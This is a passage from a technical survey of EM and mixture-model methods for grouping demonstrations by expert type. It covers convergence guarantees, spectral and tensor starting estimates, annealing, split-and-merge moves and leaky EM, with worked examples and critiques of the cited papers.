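Under these assumptions, the contraction argument carries over. If the start is within $r$ of the true parameters and $\kappa<1$, then with high probability EM converges at a constant rate to a neighbourhood of those parameters, which can be made as small as desired with a long enough recording. However, the theorem assumes $\kappa<1$ and does not prove it, and it gives no values for $r$ or the length of recording. Zhang and Paschalidis also give no method for finding such a start.

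The result applies to models in which the intention changes within a trajectory. It doesn't cover drivers whose type stays fixed for the whole demonstration, since a positive $\zeta$ rules out a fixed type.

### Where the guarantees stop

#### Neural network policies

The contraction argument measures error as distance from a single best set of parameters. A neural network has no such set, because renumbering its hidden units gives the same policy with different weights. Many networks also have directions in which the weights can change without affecting behaviour. The curvature $\lambda$ is zero along those directions, so $\gamma/\lambda$ is undefined.

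Measuring distance between the policies' action probabilities would avoid this, but two other steps of the proof would still fail. First, the M-step of a neural policy can reach different solutions depending on where training begins, so $M(\theta)$ is not a well-defined point. Second, the proof requires $M_n$ to stay close to $M$ for every fit in the region, and a network that memorises its demonstrations may violate this even with a large log.

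#### Approximate M-steps

An inexact M-step does less damage if it keeps improving. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that a single gradient step per round also contracts, under a condition like the one for $\gamma$ and with a suitable step size, by the factor

$$1-\frac{2(\lambda-\gamma)}{\mu+\lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest curvature of $Q(\cdot\mid\theta^*)$. With $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\mu=100$, the factor is 0.986, compared with 0.3 for a full M-step. Cutting the error tenfold then takes 165 rounds instead of two. Badly scaled reward features produce this kind of gap between $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

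They also analyse a version that uses one new data item per step. Its average squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$, but it must start within $r/2$ of the truth, and the program needs the value of $r$ to keep the estimates from drifting too far.

If approximate planning puts every M-step up to $\delta$ away from its exact solution, the same derivation gives a higher noise floor of $(\varepsilon+\delta)/(1-\kappa)$. More demonstrations reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

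#### A wrong model

The guarantees for specific mixtures assume that the data come from the model being fitted, which, as Jin and colleagues point out, nobody expects in practice. But the core of the contraction argument uses only the fact that $\theta^*$ maximises the population likelihood, so it can also apply around the best-fitting parameters of a wrong model. In that case, EM may converge quickly and reliably to types of expert that do not exist.

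For example, suppose each driver has their own probability of taking the main road, spread evenly between 0 and 1, instead of belonging to one of two types. If we fit the earlier model with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ to five junctions per driver, EM with unlimited data converges to $p=0.78$. Near that solution, each round shrinks the error to about 16% of its previous size, compared with 37% when the two types were real.

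## Starting estimates that come with a proof

EM's convergence results assume a starting estimate close to the true parameters. For some models, a program can compute such an estimate directly from averages of the data, and EM then refines it. Computing the estimate doesn't involve searching for a maximum of the likelihood, so it can't stop at a poor local optimum, and researchers have proved that the estimate is accurate given enough data. These proofs give conditions under which the initial clusters will be mostly right, which the LiMIIRL bound assumes.

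### What averages of products reveal

Suppose two equally common types of driver take the main road with probabilities $p$ and $q$ at every junction. The overall share of main roads gives only their average, $m=(p+q)/2$. To separate them, take two different junctions on the same trip and count how often the driver takes the main road at both. For a driver of a given type the two choices are independent, so this happens with probability $p^2$ for one type and $q^2$ for the other. The overall rate is $c=(p^2+q^2)/2$, and therefore

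$$c-m^2=\Big(\frac{p-q}{2}\Big)^2,\qquad p,q=m\pm\sqrt{c-m^2}.$$

In the log of four taxi trips used earlier (MMM, MMS, SSS and SSS), $m$ is 5/12. The driver took the main road at both junctions in all three pairs from MMM, in one of the three pairs from MMS, and in none from the other trips, so $c=1/3$. The formula gives $p=0.816$ and $q=0.017$, with a log-likelihood of −5.57. One round of soft EM from these estimates raises it to −5.47. Soft EM started from 0.6 and 0.4 reached only −7.10 after one round.

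The two junctions have to be different. If we square each trip's share of main roads instead, chance variation within trips raises the average from 0.333 to 0.361, and the formula gives $q = -0.016$, which can't be a probability. In such a small log, $c$ can also fall below $m^2$ by chance, and then the formula has no solution. If the mixture weights are unknown too, we need a third equation, from products of three choices.

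A policy usually has many probabilities. If the vector $b_k$ lists those of type $k$, the average products of all pairs of entries form the matrix

$$M=\sum_k\rho_k\,b_kb_k^\top.$$

$M$ has at most K non-zero eigenvalues, however long the vectors $b_k$ are, and the matching eigenvectors span the same subspace as those vectors. Spectral methods use eigenvectors or singular vectors in this way to reduce a problem with hundreds of dimensions to one with K or fewer.

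The matrix doesn't determine which vectors in this subspace belong to the types. For example, if there are two equally common types, $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(b_1-b_2)/\sqrt2$ give the same $M$ as $b_1$ and $b_2$. A program can search the subspace for the right vectors, or project the demonstrations onto it and cluster them there. It can also average products of three entries and arrange the averages in a three-way array called a tensor. If the types' vectors are linearly independent, the tensor determines them uniquely.

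### Starts for mixed regressions

In *Alternating Minimization for Mixed Linear Regression*, Yi, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2013) developed a spectral starting estimate for a mixture of two noiseless regressions, $y=\beta_k^\top x$, based on the average of $y^2xx^\top$ over the data. If the features are independent standard Gaussians and both coefficient vectors have length one, the expected average for type $k$ is $I+2\beta_k\beta_k^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

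For two equally common types with $\beta_1=(1,0,0)$ and $\beta_2=(0.6,0.8,0)$, the eigenvalues of the pooled average are 2.6, 1.4 and 1. The smallest belongs to the third feature, which neither type responds to, and the other two eigenvectors span the plane that contains $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The first eigenvector points midway between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so it would be a poor estimate of either. The program therefore tries pairs of directions around a circle in the plane and keeps the pair that fits the responses best. The size of this search doesn't depend on the number of features.

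Yi and colleagues prove that, with $d$ features and noiseless responses, about $d\log^2d$ data items are enough to get a starting estimate within a fixed distance of the truth. EM then halves the error in each round if it gets fresh data each time. Reaching the same precision from the eigenvectors alone would take far more data, because their error shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

In a simulation with 10 features and 300 data items, EM from the spectral start recovered both types exactly after seven rounds, while EM from random starts was still far from the true types. Some of this gain may be due to the use of hard assignments in EM. For two opposite types, soft EM with unlimited data needs no special start.

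With more types, searching the subspace soon becomes impractical. In *Solving a Mixture of Many Random Linear Equations by Tensor Decomposition*, Yi, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2016) used a tensor to get the starting estimates instead, and proved that EM then reaches the global optimum, again without noise. The amount of data needed grows linearly with the number of features and polynomially with K. Earlier tensor methods needed much more data. *A Convex Formulation for Mixed Regression with Two Components* (2013) reports that one of them needs on the order of the sixth power of the number of features. For the 24 features in the Porto taxi data, that is 191 million data points before any constant factor.

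### Clustering trajectories from Markov chains and decision processes

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, apply the spectral approach to trajectories from K Markov decision processes (MDPs) that differ in where the same action leads. The method also covers Markov chains, which have no actions. It has five steps:

1. **Split the data.** Divide each trajectory into four equal segments and use only the second and fourth. The gap between them makes them nearly independent, like the two junctions in the taxi example. Set aside half of the trajectories for step 2 and the other half for steps 3 and 4.
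2. **Estimate a subspace.** For each state–action pair, estimate a trajectory's next-state probabilities once from each segment. Multiply the two estimates to form a matrix, average the matrices over trajectories, and keep the top K eigenvectors.
3. **Measure distances.** For two trajectories, subtract one's next-state estimates from the other's in each segment and project the differences onto the subspace. The inner product of the two projected differences estimates how far apart the trajectories are at that state–action pair. The distance is the largest such value over frequently visited pairs.
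4. **Cluster.** Link trajectories whose distance is below a threshold, then apply spectral clustering to the resulting graph.
5. **Refine and classify.** Estimate a model for each cluster and use the models to classify the trajectories from step 2. EM can then refine the assignments.

The distance in step 3 is close to zero for trajectories of the same type and close to a positive number for trajectories of different types. One trajectory may visit a state only a few times, so its next-state estimates are noisy, but the projection removes most of the noise. The subspace comes from many trajectories together, so more trajectories can partly compensate for short ones.

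Kausik and colleagues recommend softening the cluster labels before EM starts. They assign 80% of each trajectory's weight to its own cluster and spread the other 20% evenly over all components, so with two components the responsibilities start at 0.9 and 0.1. They found that this can help EM reach the global optimum.

#### Conditions for exact recovery

The guarantee depends on how long a process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$. It also requires a visible difference between every two types. There must be a state–action pair that both types visit at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and their next-state probabilities there must be at least $\Delta$ apart in Euclidean distance. Let $S$ be the number of states and $\rho_{\min}$ the share of the rarest type. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method needs

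$$\frac{K^2S}{\rho_{\min}^2\,\alpha^3\,\Delta^8}\ \text{trajectories of length}\ \frac{K^{3/2}\,t_{\text{mix}}}{\alpha^3\,\Delta^6}.$$

It then labels every trajectory correctly with high probability, even without EM. (The abstract swaps the two requirements, making the length depend on the number of states and the number of trajectories on the mixing time.)

Halving $\Delta$ multiplies the required number of trajectories by 256 and their required length by 64. If all types are equally common, $\rho_{\min}=1/K$, so the required number of trajectories grows with the fourth power of $K$. Kausik and colleagues say that the dependence on $\alpha$, $\Delta$ and $\rho_{\min}$ is conservative, so the method may work with much less data.

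#### The gridworld comparison

Kausik and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an eight-by-eight gridworld. In the second version, moves were more likely to end in the worst neighbouring cell. Both versions used the same policy, so they differed only in their transitions. The full method labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for soft EM from random starts. Guessing would give about 50% if the two versions were equally common.

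The mixing time was about 25 steps, and the clustering improved sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long. The estimated subspace had two dimensions. When the researchers replaced it with a random subspace, they needed about 50 of the 64 dimensions for good results.

The gain may be smaller when compared with keeping only the random start that reaches the highest likelihood. Each trial included 30 random starts, and 73.2% appears to be their average accuracy, not the accuracy of the one with the highest likelihood. The researchers' plot shows that some random starts ended at low likelihoods, and choosing by likelihood would have discarded those.

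Even so, the result is evidence against expecting EM to succeed from almost any start on mixtures of behaviour, as it does in theory for two Gaussians. This gridworld also had only two types, yet random starts often led to poor local optima. Random transition probabilities, like random policies, can produce confident but meaningless first assignments.

#### When the experts differ and the environment does not

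Drivers in the same city share its roads, so the same action has the same result whoever takes it. The types then differ only in their policies, and the guarantee for MDPs doesn't apply. The version for Markov chains still can. If we ignore the actions, a driver of type $k$ moves between states with probabilities

$$P_k(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a),$$

which usually differ between types. Treating each state and action together as one state also preserves differences between actions that lead to the same place.

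The remaining difficulty is the mixing condition. A taxi trip ends at its destination and seldom passes the same junction twice, so its second and fourth segments share few states. Recording a driver's whole week as one trajectory would fit the theory better, as long as the driver's type doesn't change during that time.

Kausik and colleagues describe a second distance, based on how often each trajectory visits each state–action pair. This distance would detect differences in policy directly, but their guarantee doesn't cover it.

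*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the policies instead, and assumes that each type always takes the same action in a given state at a given time step. Two trajectories that take different actions in the same state at the same time step must then come from different types. Clustering them is like colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. Human drivers are less consistent, and one unusual turn would wrongly separate two trips of the same type.

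### Shorter trajectories and better error rates

Even three-state trajectories carry some information about a mixture of Markov chains. For a given type and middle state, the first and last states are independent, so counts of three-state sequences can be used in the same way as pairs of junctions. Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii used this in 2016 to recover the chains from singular vectors. Kausik and colleagues point out that the method must estimate the frequency of every possible three-state sequence, a million for 100 states, and that it has no guarantee for finite samples.

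The three-state method also fails when a chain splits into parts with no transitions between them. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees* (2023) extends the method to such chains. *Markovletics* (2024) adds that with three-state trajectories, the chains must differ at every state. For longer trajectories it uses EM, which works well in practice, but it calls this a heuristic because EM has no known convergence guarantee for these mixtures.

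Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, give a stronger result for longer trajectories. They turn each trajectory of length $H$ into a vector with one entry for every possible transition:

$$\frac{N(s,s')}{\sqrt{H\,N(s)}},$$

where $N(s,s')$ counts moves from $s$ to $s'$ and $N(s)$ counts visits to $s$. This scaling gives less weight to rarely visited states, whose transition estimates are noisy. The program reduces the vectors with singular vectors and clusters them by k-means. It then fits a chain to each cluster and reassigns every trajectory to the likeliest chain, which is one round of hard EM.

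The error depends on $D$, the average log-likelihood advantage per step of the right chain over the closest wrong one. Lee and colleagues prove that the share of misplaced trajectories falls exponentially with $HD$, where $H$ is the trajectory length, at a rate that also depends on how quickly the chains mix. They also prove that, to classify almost every trajectory correctly, any method that adapts to small changes in the labels needs $HD$ to be at least of the order of the logarithm of the number of trajectories. For 1,000 trajectories and $D=0.1$, $H$ must be at least of the order of 70 steps.

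Their conditions are also milder than those of Kausik and colleagues when the chains visit all states evenly. The table compares the two for 100 states and three equally common types. It treats the separation between types as constant and leaves out mixing times, logarithms and constant factors, so only the contrast is meaningful.

| Requirement | Kausik and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
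| Length of each trajectory | $K^{3/2}S^3$, about 5.2 million | The larger of $S^2$ and $KS$, here 10,000 |
| Amount of data | $K^2S^4$ trajectories, or 900 million | $KS^2$ steps in total, or 30,000 |

In simulations with ten states and three types, the clustering stage alone beat the method of Kausik and colleagues, whose accuracy depended heavily on the distance threshold. The likelihood step brought the error close to that of a classifier given the true chains. The proof needs only one likelihood step, but the error kept falling for about five or six steps, especially with short trajectories.

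Lee and colleagues also tested their method on the listening histories of ten Last.fm users. They divided each history into 75 sequences of music genres and tried to group the sequences by listener. Their method again did much better than that of Kausik and colleagues, although the data broke some of the theorem's assumptions. For example, the theorem limits how much types can differ in their probability of making the same transition, so it excludes a type that never makes a transition another type makes. Neither experiment included EM from random starts, so the results don't show how much the spectral start improves on random restarts.

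### Rankings from several groups of annotators

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. An annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining item, and chooses item $i$ from the remaining set $A$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{\theta_j}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the item's utility. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

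In *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) first record each ranking as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per pair of items showing which ranks higher. For 100 items, the list has 4,950 entries. They shorten the lists by projecting them onto singular vectors, then group them with k-means. Within each group, the log-odds that annotators prefer item $i$ to item $j$ estimate the difference in utility, $\theta_i-\theta_j$, and least squares combines these differences into one utility per item. EM then refines the utilities.

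Their theorem covers K equally common groups that disagree about $L$ of the $n$ items and are indifferent among the rest. The number of rankings must be at least of the order of $K^4$ or $Kn$, whichever is larger. One part of the error bound comes from estimating the utilities and shrinks as the number of rankings grows. Another part comes from putting rankings in the wrong group, and it shrinks almost exponentially as $L$ grows but not as rankings are added. This makes sense because each extra disputed item gives more evidence about which group an existing annotator belongs to, which an extra annotator doesn't provide.

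In simulations with 100 items, five of them disputed, the spectral start was much closer to the truth than a random one. But Nguyen and Zhang compared the starting estimates before running EM, then used the spectral start for every version of EM they tested, so their comparison doesn't show whether random starts would have led EM to a worse final estimate. They also don't establish how close a start must be for EM to succeed on this model.

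The theorem assumes complete rankings. Annotators of language-model outputs usually compare a few pairs each, often on different prompts, so most of the 4,950 entries would be missing. Nguyen and Zhang suggest a different clustering method for partial rankings, but it comes without a guarantee.

### An unknown K and a wrong model

Most of these methods need K in advance. The number of large eigenvalues can suggest it, and correctly gave two in the gridworld experiment, but this count can be too low. For example, the drivers who turn left at 40%, 60% or 95% of junctions have the policies (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.95, 0.05). These vectors have only two entries each, so $M$ has only two non-zero eigenvalues for three types. A tensor method that relies on linear independence can't separate these drivers, although clustering still can.

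Lee and colleagues can estimate K if they know how quickly the chains mix. In their experiments, the estimate depended strongly on a constant in the eigenvalue threshold. With one value, the program succeeded on trajectories of a few hundred steps, but with a value 100 times larger it still failed at 20,000 steps. Given the true K, it clustered the same data perfectly. Kausik and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Fitzpatrick and Stewart that likelihood-based methods for choosing K can pick the wrong number of Markov chains even with infinite data.

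A spectral start can also depend on assumptions that EM doesn't need. In the regression example, suppose each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability instead of Gaussian. For $\beta_1=(1,0,0)$, $y^2$ is always 1, so the average of $y^2xx^\top$ is the identity matrix, which gives no information about the direction of $\beta_1$. Averaged over both types, the matrix has eigenvalues 1.48, 1 and 0.52, and the second eigenvector now points along the third feature, which neither type responds to. With more data, the estimate would only converge to the wrong plane. The likelihood that EM uses for the same regression makes no assumption about how the features vary.

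Some assumption about the features is unavoidable, though. Yi and colleagues proved in 2013 that two-type regression with arbitrary features is NP-hard even without noise, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case.

Other violations affect both stages. If all drivers avoid main roads in the rain, $c$ exceeds $m^2$ even with only one type of driver, so the formula separates wet days from dry ones, and EM can do the same.

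### Reward functions, continuous states and learned features

For reward-based components, theory is so far more developed on identifiability than on how to find a starting estimate. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) study a mixture whose types differ in their rewards and in a *temperature* parameter that controls how consistently they follow them. They prove that, in a known environment with finitely many states and with suitably normalised linear rewards, long enough trajectories determine all the parameters. A sufficient length is 2*KS* − 1 actions, where *K* is the number of reward–temperature combinations and *S* is the number of states. For two rewards, two temperatures and an eight-by-ten grid, that is 639 actions.

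By this theorem, unlimited data would determine the answer, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to compute it. The program still runs EM from many starting points, which it creates by fitting one reward to the pooled data and varying that reward. When comparing models, Zhu and colleagues report medians because some fits may have ended at poor local optima.

In simulations with two rewards and two temperatures, they also compared the correct model with a mixture of four rewards that shared one temperature. On new trajectories of 500 actions, the shared-temperature model typically did about 0.9 nats worse per trajectory than the correct one. Its extra rewards could not fully make up for the missing second temperature, and they could lead a researcher to see different goals where people differ only in consistency.

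For continuous states, the guarantees mainly concern linear systems. Kausik and colleagues adapted their method from Chen and Poor (2022), which studies mixtures of linear dynamical systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current one plus noise. They describe large and continuous state spaces outside this case as an open problem.

Gong and Saxena (2025), in *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method*, add control inputs and a full EM stage. The output of such a system depends linearly on its recent inputs, so they treat the problem as a mixture of regressions and use a tensor to estimate the components. They use the errors of these estimates to set starting values for the noise, then refine all the estimates with EM. In simulations with six systems, this method recovered the systems' responses and mixture weights more accurately than EM from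 random starts and took far fewer iterations. On brain recordings from a monkey reaching for eight targets, the method's groups matched those from separate fits for each direction better than the groups from randomly started EM did.

Gong and Saxena leave guarantees for the combined method to future work and haven't tested it on strongly nonlinear systems. A program could divide continuous states into cells and use a Markov-chain method, but the next cell would usually depend on more than the current one, which the proofs don't allow. None of these guarantees covers features learned by a neural network, which raise the same difficulty.

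## Changing the search: extra components, annealing and softer assignments

For neural policies and most reward models, no known method computes a starting point that is provably good enough. The alternative is to make EM's result depend less on where it starts. A poor fit develops in stages. First, some expert type has no component near it. The responsibilities then approach 0 or 1 before a component can move there, and the M-step fits one component to the average of several types. The remedies below act on different stages.

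### More components than expert types

Extra components affect the first stage, because two components can then start on the same type without leaving another uncovered. The table gives the chance that every type receives at least one component, assuming that each component starts at a random demonstration and all types are equally common.

| Number of types | As many components as types | Twice as many | Three times as many | Components for a 95% chance |
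|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 74% | 92% | 11 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 52% | 83% | 21 |
| 10 | 0.036% | 21% | 63% | 51 |

This is the coupon collector's problem of how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. With $n$ components, the probability that a given one of the $m$ types has none is $(1-1/m)^n\approx e^{-n/m}$, so $n$ has to be on the order of $m\log m$ for every type to be likely to have one. For ten types, one run with 51 components has the same chance of a good start as about 8,300 runs with ten components each.

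Zhou and colleagues prove that this is enough for Gaussians with the same known variance if their centres are far enough apart. They use the version of gradient EM described earlier that solves for the weights in every round, and start the centres at random data points with equal weights. With on the order of $m\log m$ components for $m$ types of similar size, the algorithm recovers the true mixture with high probability. Each fitted component either ends at a true centre or its weight shrinks to zero. A second theorem extends the result to a fixed dataset of polynomial size.

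The proof first shows that every true centre has a fitted centre nearby at the start. The true centres are so far apart that the components near one hardly affect those near another, so each group has to fit a single Gaussian. Chen and Xi showed that this problem has only one stationary point. Moving every component towards its nearest true centre therefore always lowers the loss, until the loss is small enough for a separate local argument to apply.

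Adding extra components works only if the weights are estimated rather than fixed. If six components start near three equally common types in groups of three, two and one, equal weights would give the types shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. Estimating the weights also removed the poor solution that Xu, Hsu and Maleki found for two Gaussians of unequal size. In both cases, a parameter that looks unnecessary lets EM improve the fit where it would otherwise stop.

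In simulations, Zhou and colleagues ran the algorithm 35 times for each combination of $m$ and $n$. The share of successful runs rose with $n$, and runs went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at roughly $n=m\log m$.

Rare types need many more components. A program needs 149 components for a 95% chance that at least one starts at a type with 2% of the drivers. Extra components also raise the separation that the theorem requires, which is at least a constant times $\sqrt{dn}$ standard deviations for $n$ components in $d$ dimensions. With 24 features and 51 components, $\sqrt{dn}$ is 35, but the paper doesn't give the constant. Restricting the search to the subspace that contains the true centres can replace $d$ with $m$ in this requirement.

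#### Why the last stage is slow

Once each component is close to its type, the duplicates approach the true centres slowly. Suppose two equally weighted components, centred at $y$ and $-y$, fit one Gaussian centred at zero. Their average is already correct, and the main error is that the mixture's variance is $1+y^2$ instead of 1. The loss is therefore about $y^4/4$, which is almost flat near $y=0$. In Zhou and colleagues' result, the loss eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ after $t$ rounds, so making it 100 times smaller takes ten times as many rounds.

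*Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* gives a way to speed this up, using the function $x^2+y^4$ as a model. Here $x$ stands for the error in a group's average and $y$ for the spread of the components around that average. Gradient descent quickly brings $x$ close to zero, but with a step size of 0.1 it needs about 12,000 steps to reduce $y$ from 0.1 to 0.01. The remedy is an occasional long step, the Polyak step, whose length is the remaining loss divided by the squared gradient. When $x=0$, this step changes $y$ to

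$$y-\frac{y^4}{(4y^3)^2}\,4y^3=\frac34\,y,$$

so eight such steps are enough for the same reduction. A long step can disturb $x$, so the method takes several ordinary gradient steps before the next one. The paper proves that this gives a nearly linear rate, meaning that the loss shrinks by a roughly constant factor per cycle.

In the main test, with three types and 20 components in five dimensions, the method took one Polyak step for every 20 gradient steps. It kept reducing the loss after ordinary gradient EM had slowed down. The final accuracy depends on the weights, which the algorithm freezes before the long steps begin. If a group's total weight is off by a fraction $\Delta$, the loss stops falling at a level proportional to $\Delta^2$. The Polyak step also uses the lowest attainable loss, which is known to be zero in the simulations. With real demonstrations, a program would have to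 estimate the best attainable likelihood.

The slow stage may not matter much for imitating the drivers, since two components a tenth of a standard deviation apart describe almost the same behaviour. It matters more for counting the types, because someone has to decide which components are duplicates.

#### Merging the duplicates

Deleting components with very small weights leaves some duplicates. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* reports trials that fitted 20 components to data from three types. After 50 rounds, more than three components usually still had weights above 1%.

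Two identical components can be replaced by one with their combined weight, and the likelihood stays the same. If components are merely similar, a program can merge them, refit the result and check how much the likelihood falls on new demonstrations. In the earlier example with 100 junctions per driver, replacing left-turn probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 with 0.95 lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.1 nats per driver. Merging the types at 0.40 and 0.60 lowers it by about 2 nats. Components should be compared by their behaviour instead of their parameters, because very different parameters can produce the same choices.

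#### What is missing for policies

The proof doesn't carry over to policies, partly because it needs each component to start near a type. A random data point is close enough to its Gaussian's centre when the types are very far apart, but one demonstration doesn't determine a policy. The proof also relies on the fact that a group of Gaussian components can fit a single type in only one way. Several neural policies can fit one type by each memorising some of that type's demonstrations, and adding components leaves fewer demonstrations for each.

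The approach is still worth testing because it could save a lot of time. With the planning times assumed earlier, one run with 21 reward components for five types takes about nine hours, while 77 runs with five components take almost a week. This assumes that the larger mixture needs no more rounds than a five-component mixture.

### Annealing

Annealing acts on the second stage, when responsibilities become too firm for components to move between types. It raises each component's probability to a power $b$ between 0 and 1 before the E-step normalises them:

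$$u_{ik}(b)=\frac{\big(\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)\big)^b}{\sum_j\big(\rho_j\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_j)\big)^b}.$$

The number $1/b$ is called the temperature. When $b$ is close to zero, every component gets nearly the same responsibility, and $b=1$ gives ordinary EM. The program starts with a small $b$, runs EM until it converges, and then increases $b$ gradually. The M-step stays the same. At each fixed $b$, EM never lowers a modified version of the bound $F$ in which the entropy of the responsibilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is multiplied by $1/b$.

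The earlier poor fit to three types of driver had components at 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95. The table shows the combined responsibility of the two duplicate components at 0.95 for typical drivers at two temperatures.

| Left turns out of 100 | $b=1$ | $b=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about $e^{-112}$ | 0.7% |
| 60 | about $e^{-53}$ | 12% |
| 95 | almost 100% | 96% |

At $b=0.05$, the log-odds for the driver with 60 left turns shrink from −53.6 to −2.7. The first refit then lowers both duplicates from 0.95 to about 0.91 and the second to about 0.85, whereas at $b=1$ they would hardly have moved.

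When $b$ is below 0.043, all the components merge into the best single policy. A small difference between components normally grows by a factor of 23.5 per round on these data, but tempering multiplies that factor by $b$, so below this threshold the difference shrinks. This explains why Ueda and Nakano, in *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, describe their estimates as "free of the initial parameter values". As $b$ rises, the components first separate into one group for the two types at 0.40 and 0.60 and another for the type at 0.95. The first group can split again when $b$ passes about 0.2. The program has to add small random differences as $b$ rises, because identical components never separate.

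#### Why a slow schedule can still fail

A slow schedule should reach the correct fit in this example because the group that needs two of the three components contains two thirds of the drivers. When the mixture weights are fixed and equal, the best fit just after the first split divides the components between the two sides as nearly as possible in proportion to their shares of the drivers. A side's share of the drivers need not match its share of the types.

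For example, suppose half of all drivers belong to one type, and three smaller types share the other half equally. Each type is a Gaussian with unit variance, and the centres are at 100 for the large type and −6, 0 and 6 for the small ones. With four components, the best tempered fit after the first split has two components on each side. At $b=0.01$, the odds against assigning a driver to a component on the other side are already about $e^{50}$ to 1. The three small types start to separate only at $b=0.04$, and by then just two components are available for them. At $b=1$, the fit is a poor local optimum, about 1.15 nats per driver worse than the best one.

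Increasing $b$ more slowly doesn't help here, because the wrong solution is already the best one at the intermediate temperatures. Restarting doesn't help much either, because if annealing has made the result independent of the start, every run will reach the same wrong answer.

### Split-and-merge moves

Another approach is to repair a poor fit after EM reaches it. *SMEM Algorithm for Mixture Models* (Ueda, Nakano and colleagues, 1998) presents an algorithm for fits that merge some types and duplicate others. It merges two components and splits a third at the same time, so the total number doesn't change. In tests on Gaussian mixtures and a related model, it improved the likelihood of both training and held-out data.

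In the driver example, the move merges the two components at 0.95 and replaces the one at 0.50 with a pair at 0.495 and 0.505. With mixture weights fixed at one third, this immediately raises the average log-likelihood by 0.23 nats, because two thirds of the drivers now have two components instead of one. The drivers assigned to the old component vary about five times as much as they would under a single policy, so the gap between the new components grows roughly fivefold per round at first. The components soon reach 0.40 and 0.60, which brings the total gain to about 1.15 nats per driver.

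A program has to choose which components to merge and which to split, and there are 30 possible combinations for five components and 360 for ten. Duplicate components have similar responsibilities for the same drivers, so a simple way to find them is to multiply two components' responsibilities for each driver and add up the results. A component whose drivers vary too much is a candidate for splitting. The program can then try the most promising combinations, refitting the three components involved each time and keeping the change only if the likelihood improves.

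Accepted moves never reduce the likelihood, but the procedure can stop when none of the moves it tries helps, even if a better fit exists. Refitting rewards also takes a lot of computation, and a newly split neural policy may need many training steps before its advantage shows.

### Leaky assignments

Hard EM also has a problem with small groups, because the M-step has very little data to fit a component if only two people are assigned to it. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PREC, a method that groups users and learns one reward function per group. Each user labels short robot movements as good or bad. A network trained beforehand to predict the robot's next state turns the movements into features, from which each component learns a reward.

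PREC's E-step assigns user $i$ entirely to the most likely component $\hat z_i$. In the M-step, every other component also gets a small part of that user's data:

$$\omega_{ik}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k=\hat z_i,\\ \nu & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The experiments use a leak of $\nu=0.05$. With 30 users, a component that has only two of them gives the other 28 a combined weight of 1.4, or 41% of its total. When the groups are of equal size, users outside the group supply 9% of a component's weight with three components and 17% with five. An empty component trains on everyone equally and becomes a pooled model, which is more useful than one with no data. But the leak also pulls a small group's reward towards the majority's preferences, even if EM has identified the group correctly.

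#### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed mixture weights, neither step of leaky EM lowers a particular objective, so its values converge. This objective is the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood, with each user's probabilities $q_i$ obtained by dividing the weights $\omega_{ik}$ by $1+\nu(K-1)$. The E-step finds the best user assignments for this bound and the M-step improves the rewards, so the proof is the standard one for EM with a restricted choice of $q$.

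The theorem doesn't guarantee that the likelihood rises in every round or that the rewards converge to the global optimum. The bound is below the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between $q_i$ and the true responsibilities, summed over users. When a user's labels clearly favour one component, the true responsibilities are close to 0 and 1, so the leak keeps the bound below the log-likelihood even at the correct rewards.

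The leak also doesn't repair merged types the way annealing can. In the driver example, hard EM with a 5% leak would lower duplicates at 0.95 to about 0.88, but the odds that a driver with 60 left turns belongs to the merged component would still be about $e^{23}$. The leak gives the same weight to every component that doesn't win, whereas tempering gives more responsibility to a component that nearly fits the driver.

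#### What the ablation found

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 artificial users. They trained one policy per group and measured how well it matched each user's true preferences. The table shows the average score for the worst-off 30% of users, averaged again over mixtures with two, three and five components. Higher is better. The versions without the pretrained encoder used an ordinary network instead.

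| Robot | Hard EM, no pretrained encoder | Leaky EM, no pretrained encoder | Hard EM, pretrained encoder | Leaky EM, pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| Ant | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.165 |
| Hopper | 0.564 | 0.510 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.188 | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.481 |

With the pretrained encoder, the leak helped on every robot, most on Walker2d (0.364 to 0.481). Without the encoder, the leak more than doubled the Walker2d score but made Hopper worse on all three of the paper's welfare measures, so its benefit seems to depend on the encoder. The paper describes the version with neither the encoder nor the leak as the weakest, which is not true for Hopper. The ablation also doesn't report whether the leak improved the grouping of users or only made the rewards less noisy.

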